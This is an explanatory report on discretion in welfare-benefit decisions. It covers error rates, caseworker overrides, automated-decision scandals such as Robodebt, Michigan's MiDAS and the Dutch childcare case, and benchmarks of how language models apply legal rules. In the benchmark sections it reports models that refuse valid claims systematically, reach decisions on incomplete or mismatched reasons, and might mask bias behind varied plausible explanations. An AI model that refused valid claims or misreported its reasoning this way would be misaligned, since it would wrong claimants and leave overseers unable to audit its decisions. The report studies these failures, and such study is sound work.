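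The better-known measure is the payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments. It was 10.93% in fiscal year 2024 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *USDA Releases Annual SNAP Payment Error Rates for FY 2024*, 2025) and 10.62% the following year (USDA, 2026). Both are well above the 6% at which a state must produce a plan to correct its errors. USDA says the rate doesn't measure fraud. Feeding America (2026), a charity network that campaigns on hunger, blames outdated technology, staff shortages, incomplete files and layers of rules. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that the rate is sensitive and can fluctuate a lot.

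A family that the agency wrongly turned away receives no payment, so it doesn't appear in the payment error rate. A manager worried about the 6% threshold therefore has a reason to want one more payslip before approving a doubtful claim, because if the family never sends it, the refusal doesn't raise the error rate. States also have to watch other measures. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists payment accuracy, case and procedural errors, and timeliness as the three areas on which the federal government evaluates the state. Caseworkers who try to improve one can easily make another worse.

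Magesh and colleagues also give an error rate of 20% to 40% for the Labor Department's workers' compensation system, but this figure is much harder to trace. Their reference combines the title of a 2008 US Government Accountability Office report on improper payments with a report number from the 2001 series. A report on improper payments also might not measure wrong decisions about eligibility. It would be unwise to use the figure as a benchmark for people or machines.

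Appeals give another rough indication. Maestas and colleagues report that about three-quarters of disability applicants who took a refusal to a judge eventually got benefits. Not all of those refusals were mistakes, since applicants can bring new evidence to the hearing and their health may have worsened. Cases that reached a judge had taken 811 days on average in 2006. But about 35% of the people whom examiners refused never reached a judge. At most, the state office that had refused them reviewed the claim again.

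### When departing from the pattern helps

The best evidence that discretion can do some good as well as cause trouble comes from services for homeless people in St. Louis. Between 2008 and 2014, caseworkers there used professional judgement, without a scoring formula, to place households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarce but lasts longer and offers more support.

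*Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) looked for the simple rules that these caseworkers seemed to be following. A short decision tree, which sorts households by a few questions in sequence, could predict many of the placements. The paper treated the rest as uses of discretion, some of which favoured less vulnerable households. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how language models rank homeless households, summarises the earlier result as showing that the favoured households also gained more from the intensive help.

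The households that benefited from the departures gained more than others, which suggests the departures weren't whims or mistakes. The caseworkers apparently knew something that the tree's questions didn't capture. For example, a mother might have mentioned on the phone that a job was waiting for her if she could stay at one address for six months. The job would make transitional housing much more useful to her, but it would be easy to overlook in a form about income and disability.

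Whether this counts as good discretion depends on what the housing is for. Homeless services often have a policy of helping the most vulnerable first, but their funders judge them by how many households stay housed. These goals can favour different families. If a caseworker gives the last place to the mother with the job offer, the housing figures improve, but somebody in a worse state stays in the shelter. Outcome data can show that the caseworker predicted the benefits well, but not that maximising benefit was the right goal.

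### Exceptions as a budget

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) followed this up with a mathematical model of when a caseworker should make an exception. They assume that exceptions are limited, because places run out and managers get suspicious of staff who depart from policy too often. In each period, two households arrive for one place. By default, the more vulnerable household gets it. The caseworker can override this and give the place to the other household, but only *K* times in *T* periods. The value of an override is how much more the less vulnerable household would benefit from the place. Half the time an override has no value, because the more vulnerable household would benefit more.

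The best strategy is to use an override only if the gain today is at least as large as the value of keeping it for later. That value is the difference between the total benefit the caseworker can expect when starting the next period with the override and when starting without it. With τ periods left and *k* overrides in hand, it is V(τ − 1, *k*) − V(τ − 1, *k* − 1), where V is the total benefit expected from that point on.

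Suppose a caseworker has two weeks and one override. Each week, there is a 50% chance that using the override would gain 10 points of welfare and a 50% chance that it would gain nothing. Saving it for the second week is worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first week if it would gain 10. Now suppose that when an override does help, it gains 2 points nine times out of ten and 82 points one time out of ten. The average gain when it helps is still 10 points, and waiting is still worth 5, but the caseworker should now use the override in the first week only if it would gain 82. The chance of using it in the first week falls from 50% to 5%.

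If every gain in the example were a thousand times larger, so would be the value of waiting, and the choices would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad family of distributions. How often an ideal caseworker makes exceptions depends on how the gains are distributed, especially how rare the very large ones are, but not on their overall size. In their simulations with five overrides and 20 periods, the caseworker who faced rare large gains saved most overrides for the end, while the one who faced fairly even gains used them at a nearly constant rate.

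Under this model, a rational caseworker with no prejudice can treat identical households differently because of when they come, which is awkward for anyone who wants like cases to be treated alike. In the second version of the example, a household that would gain 2 points gets no exception in the first week. An identical household gets one in the second week if the override is still unused, because there is nothing left to save it for.

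The researchers then compared the decisions that went against the decision tree each day in the St. Louis records with the number of people who had recently left each kind of housing. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to the shelter against the tree's prediction. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 people, was associated with 19% lower odds of such a decision and 10% higher odds of moving a household up into transitional housing, though the second result was only marginally significant. The pattern was reversed when more people had left the shelter.

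The odds that a placement would depart from the tree also varied with timing. They were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year begins. The model would explain this if gains were fairly even, so that caseworkers had little reason to wait. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge more ordinary explanations. Fewer staff work at weekends, and a household that has waited until Monday may be in worse shape than the usual weekday case. The effect of vacancies is also to be expected if caseworkers simply respond to scarcity, whether or not they keep a mental budget of exceptions. The data are therefore consistent with the model but only weak evidence for it.

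### What pressure does to judgement

A shortage of time probably matters as much as a shortage of housing. In the Colorado trial that Magesh and colleagues ran, adjudicators did some of their work without the language model's help. The state's quality reviewers compared the questions from that work with those the agency had originally sent for the same claims, without knowing which were which. They preferred the trial questions 56% of the time and the original ones 26%.

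The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog and saw all the relevant facts on one screen. They were also fairly experienced, managers had picked them, and they knew that someone was watching. Any of these could explain the improvement, so the trial doesn't show how much of it came from having more time. It does suggest that the quality of human judgement in a benefits office varies. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that went out on time fell from 90% to 52%, and an adjudicator with that queue is likely to send fewer questions about the employer's finances than one with time to spare. A comparison between a language model and "a human caseworker" could therefore come out differently depending on how busy the caseworker was.

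### Telling knowledge from luck

Random assignment helps separate useful judgement from arbitrary judgement. A caseworker who knows of unusual circumstances in one claimant's case has a good reason to decide that claim differently. But if two examiners get files at random, over many files they will see about the same share of claimants with unusual circumstances. A lasting gap between their overall grant rates must therefore come from the examiners, probably mostly from how strictly they read the law or how readily they believe people.

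Differences in skill could still explain part of the gap. Maestas and colleagues mention that examiners sometimes contact an applicant's doctor to clear up a point in the file. An examiner who does this often will find evidence that a colleague misses, and may grant more claims as a result. Officials certainly differ in the quality of their work. In the Colorado trial, reviewers strongly preferred the unaided questions of five adjudicators to those of two others. An agency that pushed everyone towards the average grant rate would restrain its most credulous staff, but it might also discourage examiners from contacting doctors.

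Suppose three adjudicators decide the pay-cut case. One grants benefits after calling the employer and learning that nobody else took a cut. The second refuses because people who quit within a week seem impulsive. The third refuses because the employer hasn't replied and 60 other claims are waiting. Only the first has used knowledge of the case, but the agency's statistics show just one grant and two refusals. To tell the decisions apart, the agency would have to give the same file to several people and read their reasons. Even that works only if the first adjudicator wrote down the phone call. Without that note, neither a reviewer nor anyone training a model on the file could tell whether the grant came from knowledge of the case or from sympathy.

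## What happened when governments automated decisions and removed discretion?

Having software decide every claim by the same method is an obvious remedy if outcomes depend on which adjudicator gets the file. Several governments tried versions of this before language models existed, and some of the results were disastrous for the people who relied on the benefits.

### How discretion moved to software designers

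*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large agencies. It starts from Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy, where officials decide each case themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials type the applicant's details into a program that works out much of the answer. They still have some choice about what to enter, but they can't easily act on a fact the program has no field for. In a system-level bureaucracy, software has replaced the caseworkers and decides routine cases from start to finish. The Dutch agencies for student grants and traffic fines had reached this stage.

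Once decisions are automated, the key people are systems analysts and software designers. If a statute reduces a benefit according to "income", for example, someone has to choose which database supplies the figure and what period it covers. A caseworker who chooses badly harms one claimant and may hear about it the next day, whereas a designer makes the choice for everyone, before anyone has complained, and may consider it a technical matter. Bovens and Zouridis worried about who would control the designers and how difficult cases would get fair treatment, and that worry has held up much better than their view that computers had almost perfected the execution of the law.

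### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong over this kind of choice. People on Australian income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the Department of Human Services devised the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government started it in 2015 as a budget measure. Software compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further information, the software typically divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

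In an invented example, a worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (claiming) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
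| Benefit due on actual earnings | No claim | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $150 |

The worker received $600 but, on the averaged figures, should have received $150, so the "debt" is $450 × 13 = $5,850. The worker reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially bad for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

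Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could ask the employer for payroll records. The scheme removed their judgement about whether an annual figure was evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. It also reversed the burden of proof, since people had to find payslips from several years earlier to show they owed nothing.

The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

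People soon noticed the error. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about it in 2017 and thinking that the department couldn't possibly have done such a thing. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department carried on until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that an averaged figure alone couldn't support a debt. So for about three years, the appeals system helped only some of the people who used it.

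### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, software took over the harder question of whether a claimant had committed fraud. Fraud depends on intent, so a claimant who enters last week's wages in the wrong box may be overpaid without committing fraud.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make fraud findings. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers built it to run without human oversight. Claimants sued, and a federal appeals court described their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), which it had to accept as true at that stage. They alleged that MiDAS checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. Some mismatches arose because the software spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, which was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through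 an online account the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, and the claimant had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

No official considered whether these people had meant to deceive anyone. An unanswered questionnaire was enough.

The figures for the harm vary, partly because they cover different batches of cases. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people whose claims were valid. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state had reviewed automated findings and judged 93% of them wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered about 28,000 fraud cases from those years and reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the ones it had reviewed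 so far in 2017. The errors came out through the lawsuits and the state's review of old files, and in 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials and judges did much of the damage themselves. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, and the parents must pay the rest. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays 90%, and the parents can prove they paid only €800 of their €1,000 share. A proportionate response would be to recalculate the benefit as 90% of the €9,800 they can prove, or €8,820, and ask for €180 back. Under the tax office's "all or nothing" approach, the parents would have had to repay the whole €9,000.

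Families faced such demands over very small errors, such as sending a document late. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that they sometimes had to repay tens of thousands of euros, with no opportunity to apply for debt relief. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother who claimed for an extra 30 minutes of childcare to make up for claiming too little in an earlier week. The tax office ruled this was fraud and stopped all her benefits.

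The missing judgement here was how heavily to penalise someone for a mistake. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had run the benefit as a "mass process" and that judges had failed to protect individuals (DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). A second inquiry criticised the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, for approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its consequences were known (DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law did allow proportionate demands. The statute hadn't changed, so officials had had this discretion all along, but they and the courts had interpreted the law as excluding it.

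The tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and nationality was one of its inputs. But the model didn't set how much money the office demanded.

Thousands of parents were falsely accused, and hundreds of children went into care as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but it took a lawyer, journalists and two persistent members of parliament to uncover the rest. Meanwhile, ministers and officials gave parliament late, incomplete and wrong information. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

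### An aged-care tool that assessors couldn't overrule

Australia launched the Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024, after the Robodebt report. An assessor interviews an older person and records the answers, and an algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing help at home. According to HelloCare (2025), the health department says the process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence.

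Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust the Integrated Assessment Tool's result. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing then removed most of that power for the start of a new home-care programme on 1 November 2025, as shown by instructions in its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Assessors could still override the tool to recommend a place in a residential home or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move anyone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. For example, if an assessor learned that the daughter who did all the cooking was about to move abroad, this could affect the level only through the answers to the tool's questions.

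In its defence, the department argued that people with similar needs should get similar funding from a limited budget. The findings on disability examiners and asylum judges make that a serious argument, and allowing overrides would certainly bring back some of the variation between assessors. But a consistent formula can still be wrong, and there is little evidence that this one was right. The department told assessors that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 trial assessments. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, said that judging whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker was outside their scope. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. The department did gather another 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 and adjusted the algorithm.

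In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation didn't test whether the clinical results were correct. So nobody knows how many people got the wrong level of care, but requests for review give a hint. Liao, in an article for Aged Care Guide, reports 989 requests, compared with 170 in 2024–25. Reviewers had finished with 606 decisions and changed 132 of them, or 22%, though these cases came from people who had reason to think the decision was wrong and were able to ask for a review.

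In July 2026 the government made a partial concession that would let assessment organisations refer complex cases to a senior official, the "system governor", according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). This route should open in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants assessment delegates, the officials who approve the funding, to be able to substitute their own decision, and by late November a Senate committee had also called for a human override, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

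Officials may not get to exercise discretion even after the law restores it. In 2025 the same Ombudsman investigated the automatic cancellation of job seekers' income support. The law had changed to let officials choose whether to cancel, but the agencies hadn't updated their systems, which kept cancelling payments without anyone considering the person's circumstances. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* explains that these cancellations were unlawful.

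### Would a language model have done better?

None of these systems interpreted a standard. Robodebt averaged people's income, MiDAS treated a failure to respond as proof of guilt, the Dutch model selected files, and the aged-care tool applies fixed criteria and equations to an assessor's answers. Their failures are evidence of what happens when nobody may depart from a formula, when claimants have to prove their innocence, and when no one reviews a decision unless the claimant objects. They don't show how well a machine can judge whether a pay cut is unreasonable.

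A language model might well have helped with the rigid formula. It could read a letter from the worker in the Robodebt example, notice that the job had ended in December, and ask for payslips. But a department that wanted the debts could instruct the model to accept the averaged figure unless the worker disproved it. The model would then write a more persuasive letter demanding the same $5,850. In Michigan, a model could have read a claimant's explanation and perhaps distinguished a mistake from a lie, but claimants who never saw the questionnaire would have given it no explanation to read. And a model that followed Dutch case law before October 2019 would have treated the all-or-nothing rule as correct.

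These examples favour a different reading of the scandals, in which the technology hardly matters. On this reading, agencies that are under pressure to save money and suspicious of the people they serve will harm them, whether with paper forms or a language model. Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt inquiry, had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme. But in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that the startling part was the "myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest". The Dutch inquiry of 2024 blamed stricter fraud laws, along with digitisation and budget cuts that had left people with less help filling out forms.

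This reading is probably right about the main causes, but it leaves out what caseworkers can see. Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, looked at individual debts, realised that they were false and told the head of the department in 2017. In the same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, warned in a memo that its treatment of parents was wrong. Their superiors ignored both of them, so staff with good judgement are not a sufficient safeguard, but an agency without such staff would not have received these warnings at all.

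A language model could also make the damage harder to undo. Robodebt's error was the same in every case, so once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could search for the debts that relied on averaging and refund them. One model deciding every claim might repeat an error just as widely, but the error could be a slight tendency to treat badly written claims as less credible, and each decision letter could give a different, plausible reason. Searching for a formula would not find those cases, so someone would have to reread the files.

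## How well do language models apply rules and standards when the facts are settled?

A language model that decides claims would first have to apply the law correctly when nobody disputes the facts. Some researchers have tested this with the detailed rules of benefits programmes, and others with court cases used in earlier experiments on real judges. The results depend heavily on how recent the model is, because models from 2024 made mistakes that models from 2026 often don't.

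### Turning benefits rules into code

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which a Georgetown University team published in March 2025, describes four early experiments to test whether language models could help translate eligibility policy into software. The experiments covered SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

In the first experiment, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o answered questions such as whether a single adult who can't work for medical reasons could get food assistance in Georgia. Two people who weren't experts in the states' policies scored the answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.3 for giving current information about the right state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. Questions about income limits got the least current answers.

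Next, the team gave GPT-4o the states' policy manuals, with software that retrieved passages relevant to each question. Average accuracy across the state programmes ranged from 4.2 to 5.0, but completeness still ranged only from 1.7 to 3.2. When asked who qualifies for food assistance in Georgia, the model listed being 53 to 59 years old as a condition, apparently taken from a passage about work requirements.

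GPT-4o did much better at a narrower task. The team wrote a template of eligibility rules by hand and asked the model to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got none of the income and asset limits right without the manuals, but filled in nearly every category perfectly when it had them. One of the few errors, about how long Georgia households keep their benefits before renewing, occurred because the relevant passage wasn't in the database and the model gave an answer anyway.

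In the last experiment, the team asked GPT-4o to write a program that determines whether a food assistance applicant in Georgia has to register for work. With brief instructions, it wrote a program that crashed because it relied on the applicant's school status but never collected it. Detailed instructions produced the best program, though its results were only partly correct. The team also had GPT-4o work in stages, from a summary to an outline to code, but errors accumulated and the final program didn't run. For example, the outline exempted everyone who cares for another person, while the policy exempts only those who care for a child under six or someone incapacitated.

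Later models seem to be better at this kind of translation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was relatively strong at turning legal text into logic programs without worked examples, and suggested that software could eventually encode whole legal systems this way. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reported that machine-made rules were close to human ones, but warned that ambiguous or context-dependent language could make the machine-made rules incomplete or wrong. A better model wouldn't entirely remove that problem, because someone would still have to define "unreasonable" first, as with the older expert systems.

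Models have also improved at answering benefits questions directly. In *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Propel put one question about SNAP asset limits to about 45 models and found marked improvement over 18 months. The question is easy to get wrong because most states don't apply an asset limit to most applicants, but many websites suggest that they do.

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a much broader test, with 459 SNAP scenarios and marking criteria that policy experts checked. The best score was 68.1% in the analysis published in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9% by 12 October. Models struggled most when the answer depended on a local office's procedures or a recent change in the law, or when several rules interacted. But the models also had to look up the law and question a simulated applicant, so they may have lost some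 marks by asking poor questions rather than by misapplying rules.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Even a precise rule can be hard to apply if its exceptions have exceptions. Colorado's treatment of lost overtime, with its exception for guaranteed overtime, is a mild example.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on 225 cases, many with this structure, drawn from UK immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft and a set of insurance clauses. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. When the researchers ran each of the seven failures ten more times, the model got all 70 wrong, so the mistakes weren't random. Every mistake in the March tests was a wrongful refusal. An improved prompt reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but also produced 20 wrongful approvals.

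By April, most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name and version were the same. Simpson and colleagues sell a competing system that uses a language model to write the rules and conventional software to apply them, so they have an interest in showing that language models are unreliable. The change they observed is still a practical problem for an agency, which couldn't assume in April that its March test results still held.

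### Correct decisions with incomplete reasons

An adjudicator has to explain a decision as well as get it right. Suppose a claim arrives late, but the agency has waived the deadline and the policy doesn't cover the loss. A model that refuses the claim for lateness reaches the right result for the wrong reason. The claimant might then spend weeks gathering proof of the waiver, only to be refused again because the loss isn't covered, which the first refusal letter never mentioned.

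*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often something like this happens in four kinds of task: deciding whether a policy applies, what a contract implies, how an administrative rule applies to a person, and whether a basketball transaction complies with the rules. The prompts supplied the rules and facts, sometimes with misleading extra passages or longer documents. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered 904 prompts 16 times each. The researchers checked whether the written reasoning used the required rules, settled every required condition, had evidence for its findings and combined them properly.

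| Model | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.7% | 24.8% |

Reasoning may count as "incomplete" even when it justifies the decision, such as when a claim fails on two separate grounds and the model gives only one. The figures therefore overstate how often the reasons fail to support the decision. The most common problem was that a model didn't base a finding on the rule that governed it. Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the average gap by only about two percentage points.

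Other models were poor at spotting the gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 automated evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on correct answers only. The best scored 57% on a measure of ranking complete reasoning above incomplete reasoning, where guessing scores 50%. Strong commercial models were tested only as evaluators, so the benchmark doesn't show how complete their own reasons would be. The larger model in each family had the smaller gap, which suggests that the commercial models would do better.

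Some answer keys in this field are also unreliable. RGDT-Bench takes its administrative-rule questions from an older dataset called ShARC. An audit, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), found two ShARC records in which someone in Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks about a benefit for Native American students. The model is given the same information in both records. In one, the correct response is to ask whether the person is Native American, but in the other it is "No", because of a note that the model is never given. A model that sensibly asks the question both times is marked wrong on one of them.

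### A war crimes appeal

None of these tests compared models with human officials on the same cases. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did so by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with law students. The case was an appeal to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

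Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude after the war. Half the judges received a precedent that didn't require the prosecution to prove this, which supported the conviction. The rest received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either remorseful and had joined a reconciliation commission, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His attitude had no bearing on the legal question.

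Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions to GPT-4o 25 times. The file was too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
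| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most in the first row, where most of the judges freed the sympathetic defendant and GPT-4o never did. Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's written reasons and policy in none, whereas 63% of the students discussed policy. Three judges, but not GPT-4o, gave reasons that contradicted their decisions.

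Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by the stated law and ignores sympathy. The description fits how GPT-4o treated sympathy better than how it treated the law. When precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o still upheld 76% of the convictions, a higher share than the students did. This wasn't necessarily an error, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding lower courts. Oddly, the judges upheld more convictions overall when precedent supported reversal, which may be an accident of having so few judges.

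The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no measurable effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. They also gave it Lon Fuller's story of trapped cave explorers who eat one of their companions, in which five fictional judges disagree about the law. GPT-4o predicted that those judges would also split over the war crimes appeal. But when it had to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, giving policy reasons when it decided as a "legal realist".

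Whether the defendant was sympathetic mattered only when the researchers asked the model to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court. The paper describes the model as harsher on the sympathetic defendant in that role, the opposite of what the judges had done.

Among the other models, only GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges than to the students. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the full file, differed from the judges by about 58 to 60 percentage points on average and from the students by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ from the judges by about 58 points and from the students by about 35, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent almost every time.

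### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, and a benefits adjudicator's work looks more like an ordinary dispute over which rule applies. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more routine case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver and his passenger live in one state and have an accident in another. The passenger is badly hurt, and a court has set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000. The judge has to choose between Kansas law, which would cap those damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap.

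In half the versions, the judge sits in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, the judge sits in South Dakota, which uses a standard: the judge must decide which state has "the most significant relationship" to the dispute and then follow that state's law. Klerman and Spamann treated the law of the state where both people lived as the right answer under the standard. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, for example by making someone a paramedic or a drug dealer.

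GPT-5 received each of the eight versions 25 times and applied the designated law in all 200 runs. Of the 61 judges, 32 (52%) applied it.

| Test | Accident in | Designated law | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming's rule | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota's standard | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
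| South Dakota's standard | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges followed the designated law more often under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48). Sympathy for one party had no clear effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The cap seems to have mattered more. The designated law was applied by 23 of 33 judges when it had no cap, but by only 9 of 28 when it had one. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation, whoever she was. This explanation is plausible, but there were too few judges in each group to establish it.

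GPT-5's result held when the researchers told it that it was in an experiment and that they had varied the parties' sympathetic traits on purpose. When they checked whether it might have seen the study in training, it couldn't identify where the materials came from. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's real cap in 2019, but GPT-5 applied the law in the file. This result is encouraging for an agency that wants a model to follow its current guide.

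Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the designated law every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. All 21 of GPT-4o's wrong decisions came under the standard, in versions where the designated law was Kansas's. In twelve of them, GPT-4o wrote that the two people lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident, but the law depends on where they lived when it happened. In seven, it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap.

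### Did the standard have only one right answer?

The experiment can't establish that GPT-5 handles standards as well as it handles rules, because Wyoming's and South Dakota's laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's law favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's favours the shared home. Judges who preferred the place of the accident would seem to follow the law in Wyoming and ignore it in South Dakota, even if they didn't care whether the law was a rule or a standard.

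GPT-4.1 followed the standard 100% of the time and the rule 0% of the time, which means it chose the shared home in every run. Testing it only on the standard would have produced a perfect score, even though it was ignoring the law of the forum. GPT-5 can't have been doing the same, since it changed its answer with the forum.

The experimenters also designated one answer under the standard as correct, which is a further difficulty. Klerman and Spamann thought South Dakota's courts had turned the standard into something close to a rule. Posner and Saran disagree. Under the legal text, judges are supposed to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred, and the shared home is only "likely" to be the most important factor. On this view, a judge who chose the accident state because the car rental and medical treatment were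 also there wasn't necessarily wrong.

That defence covers only some of the judges. Of the 26 who departed from the designated answer when applying the standard, 14 made the same mistake as GPT-4o about when to look at the parties' homes. The opinion that Posner and Saran quote as a possible example of legitimate judgement also contains a factual error. The judge thought the driver might have been living in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, but according to the file he had lived there all his life.

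Still, the objection limits what GPT-5's score can show about applying a word like "unreasonable". The accident file contained two precedents pointing to one answer, but an adjudicator in the pay-cut case might know every fact about the employer's finances and the other workers and still have no precedent that settles whether 29% is too much. For a more useful test, researchers could give complete pay-cut files to several experienced adjudicators and ask the model to decide the ones on which they disagreed. The researchers could then change one factor at a time, such as the employer's profits, and check whether the model's answers and reasons changed in ways the adjudicators found defensible.

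### Faithful to the law, or missing the point of it?

People who accept that GPT-5 is a formalist can still disagree about whether that is good. On the favourable reading, it does what the law requires of any official. It applied a test that the law had fixed in advance and that didn't include the passenger's or driver's charm, and it gave people in the same legal position the same result. This argument is especially strong in a benefits office, where an adjudicator who refuses a claimant for being rude, or grants a claim because of a touching story, is taking a power that the legislature didn't give.

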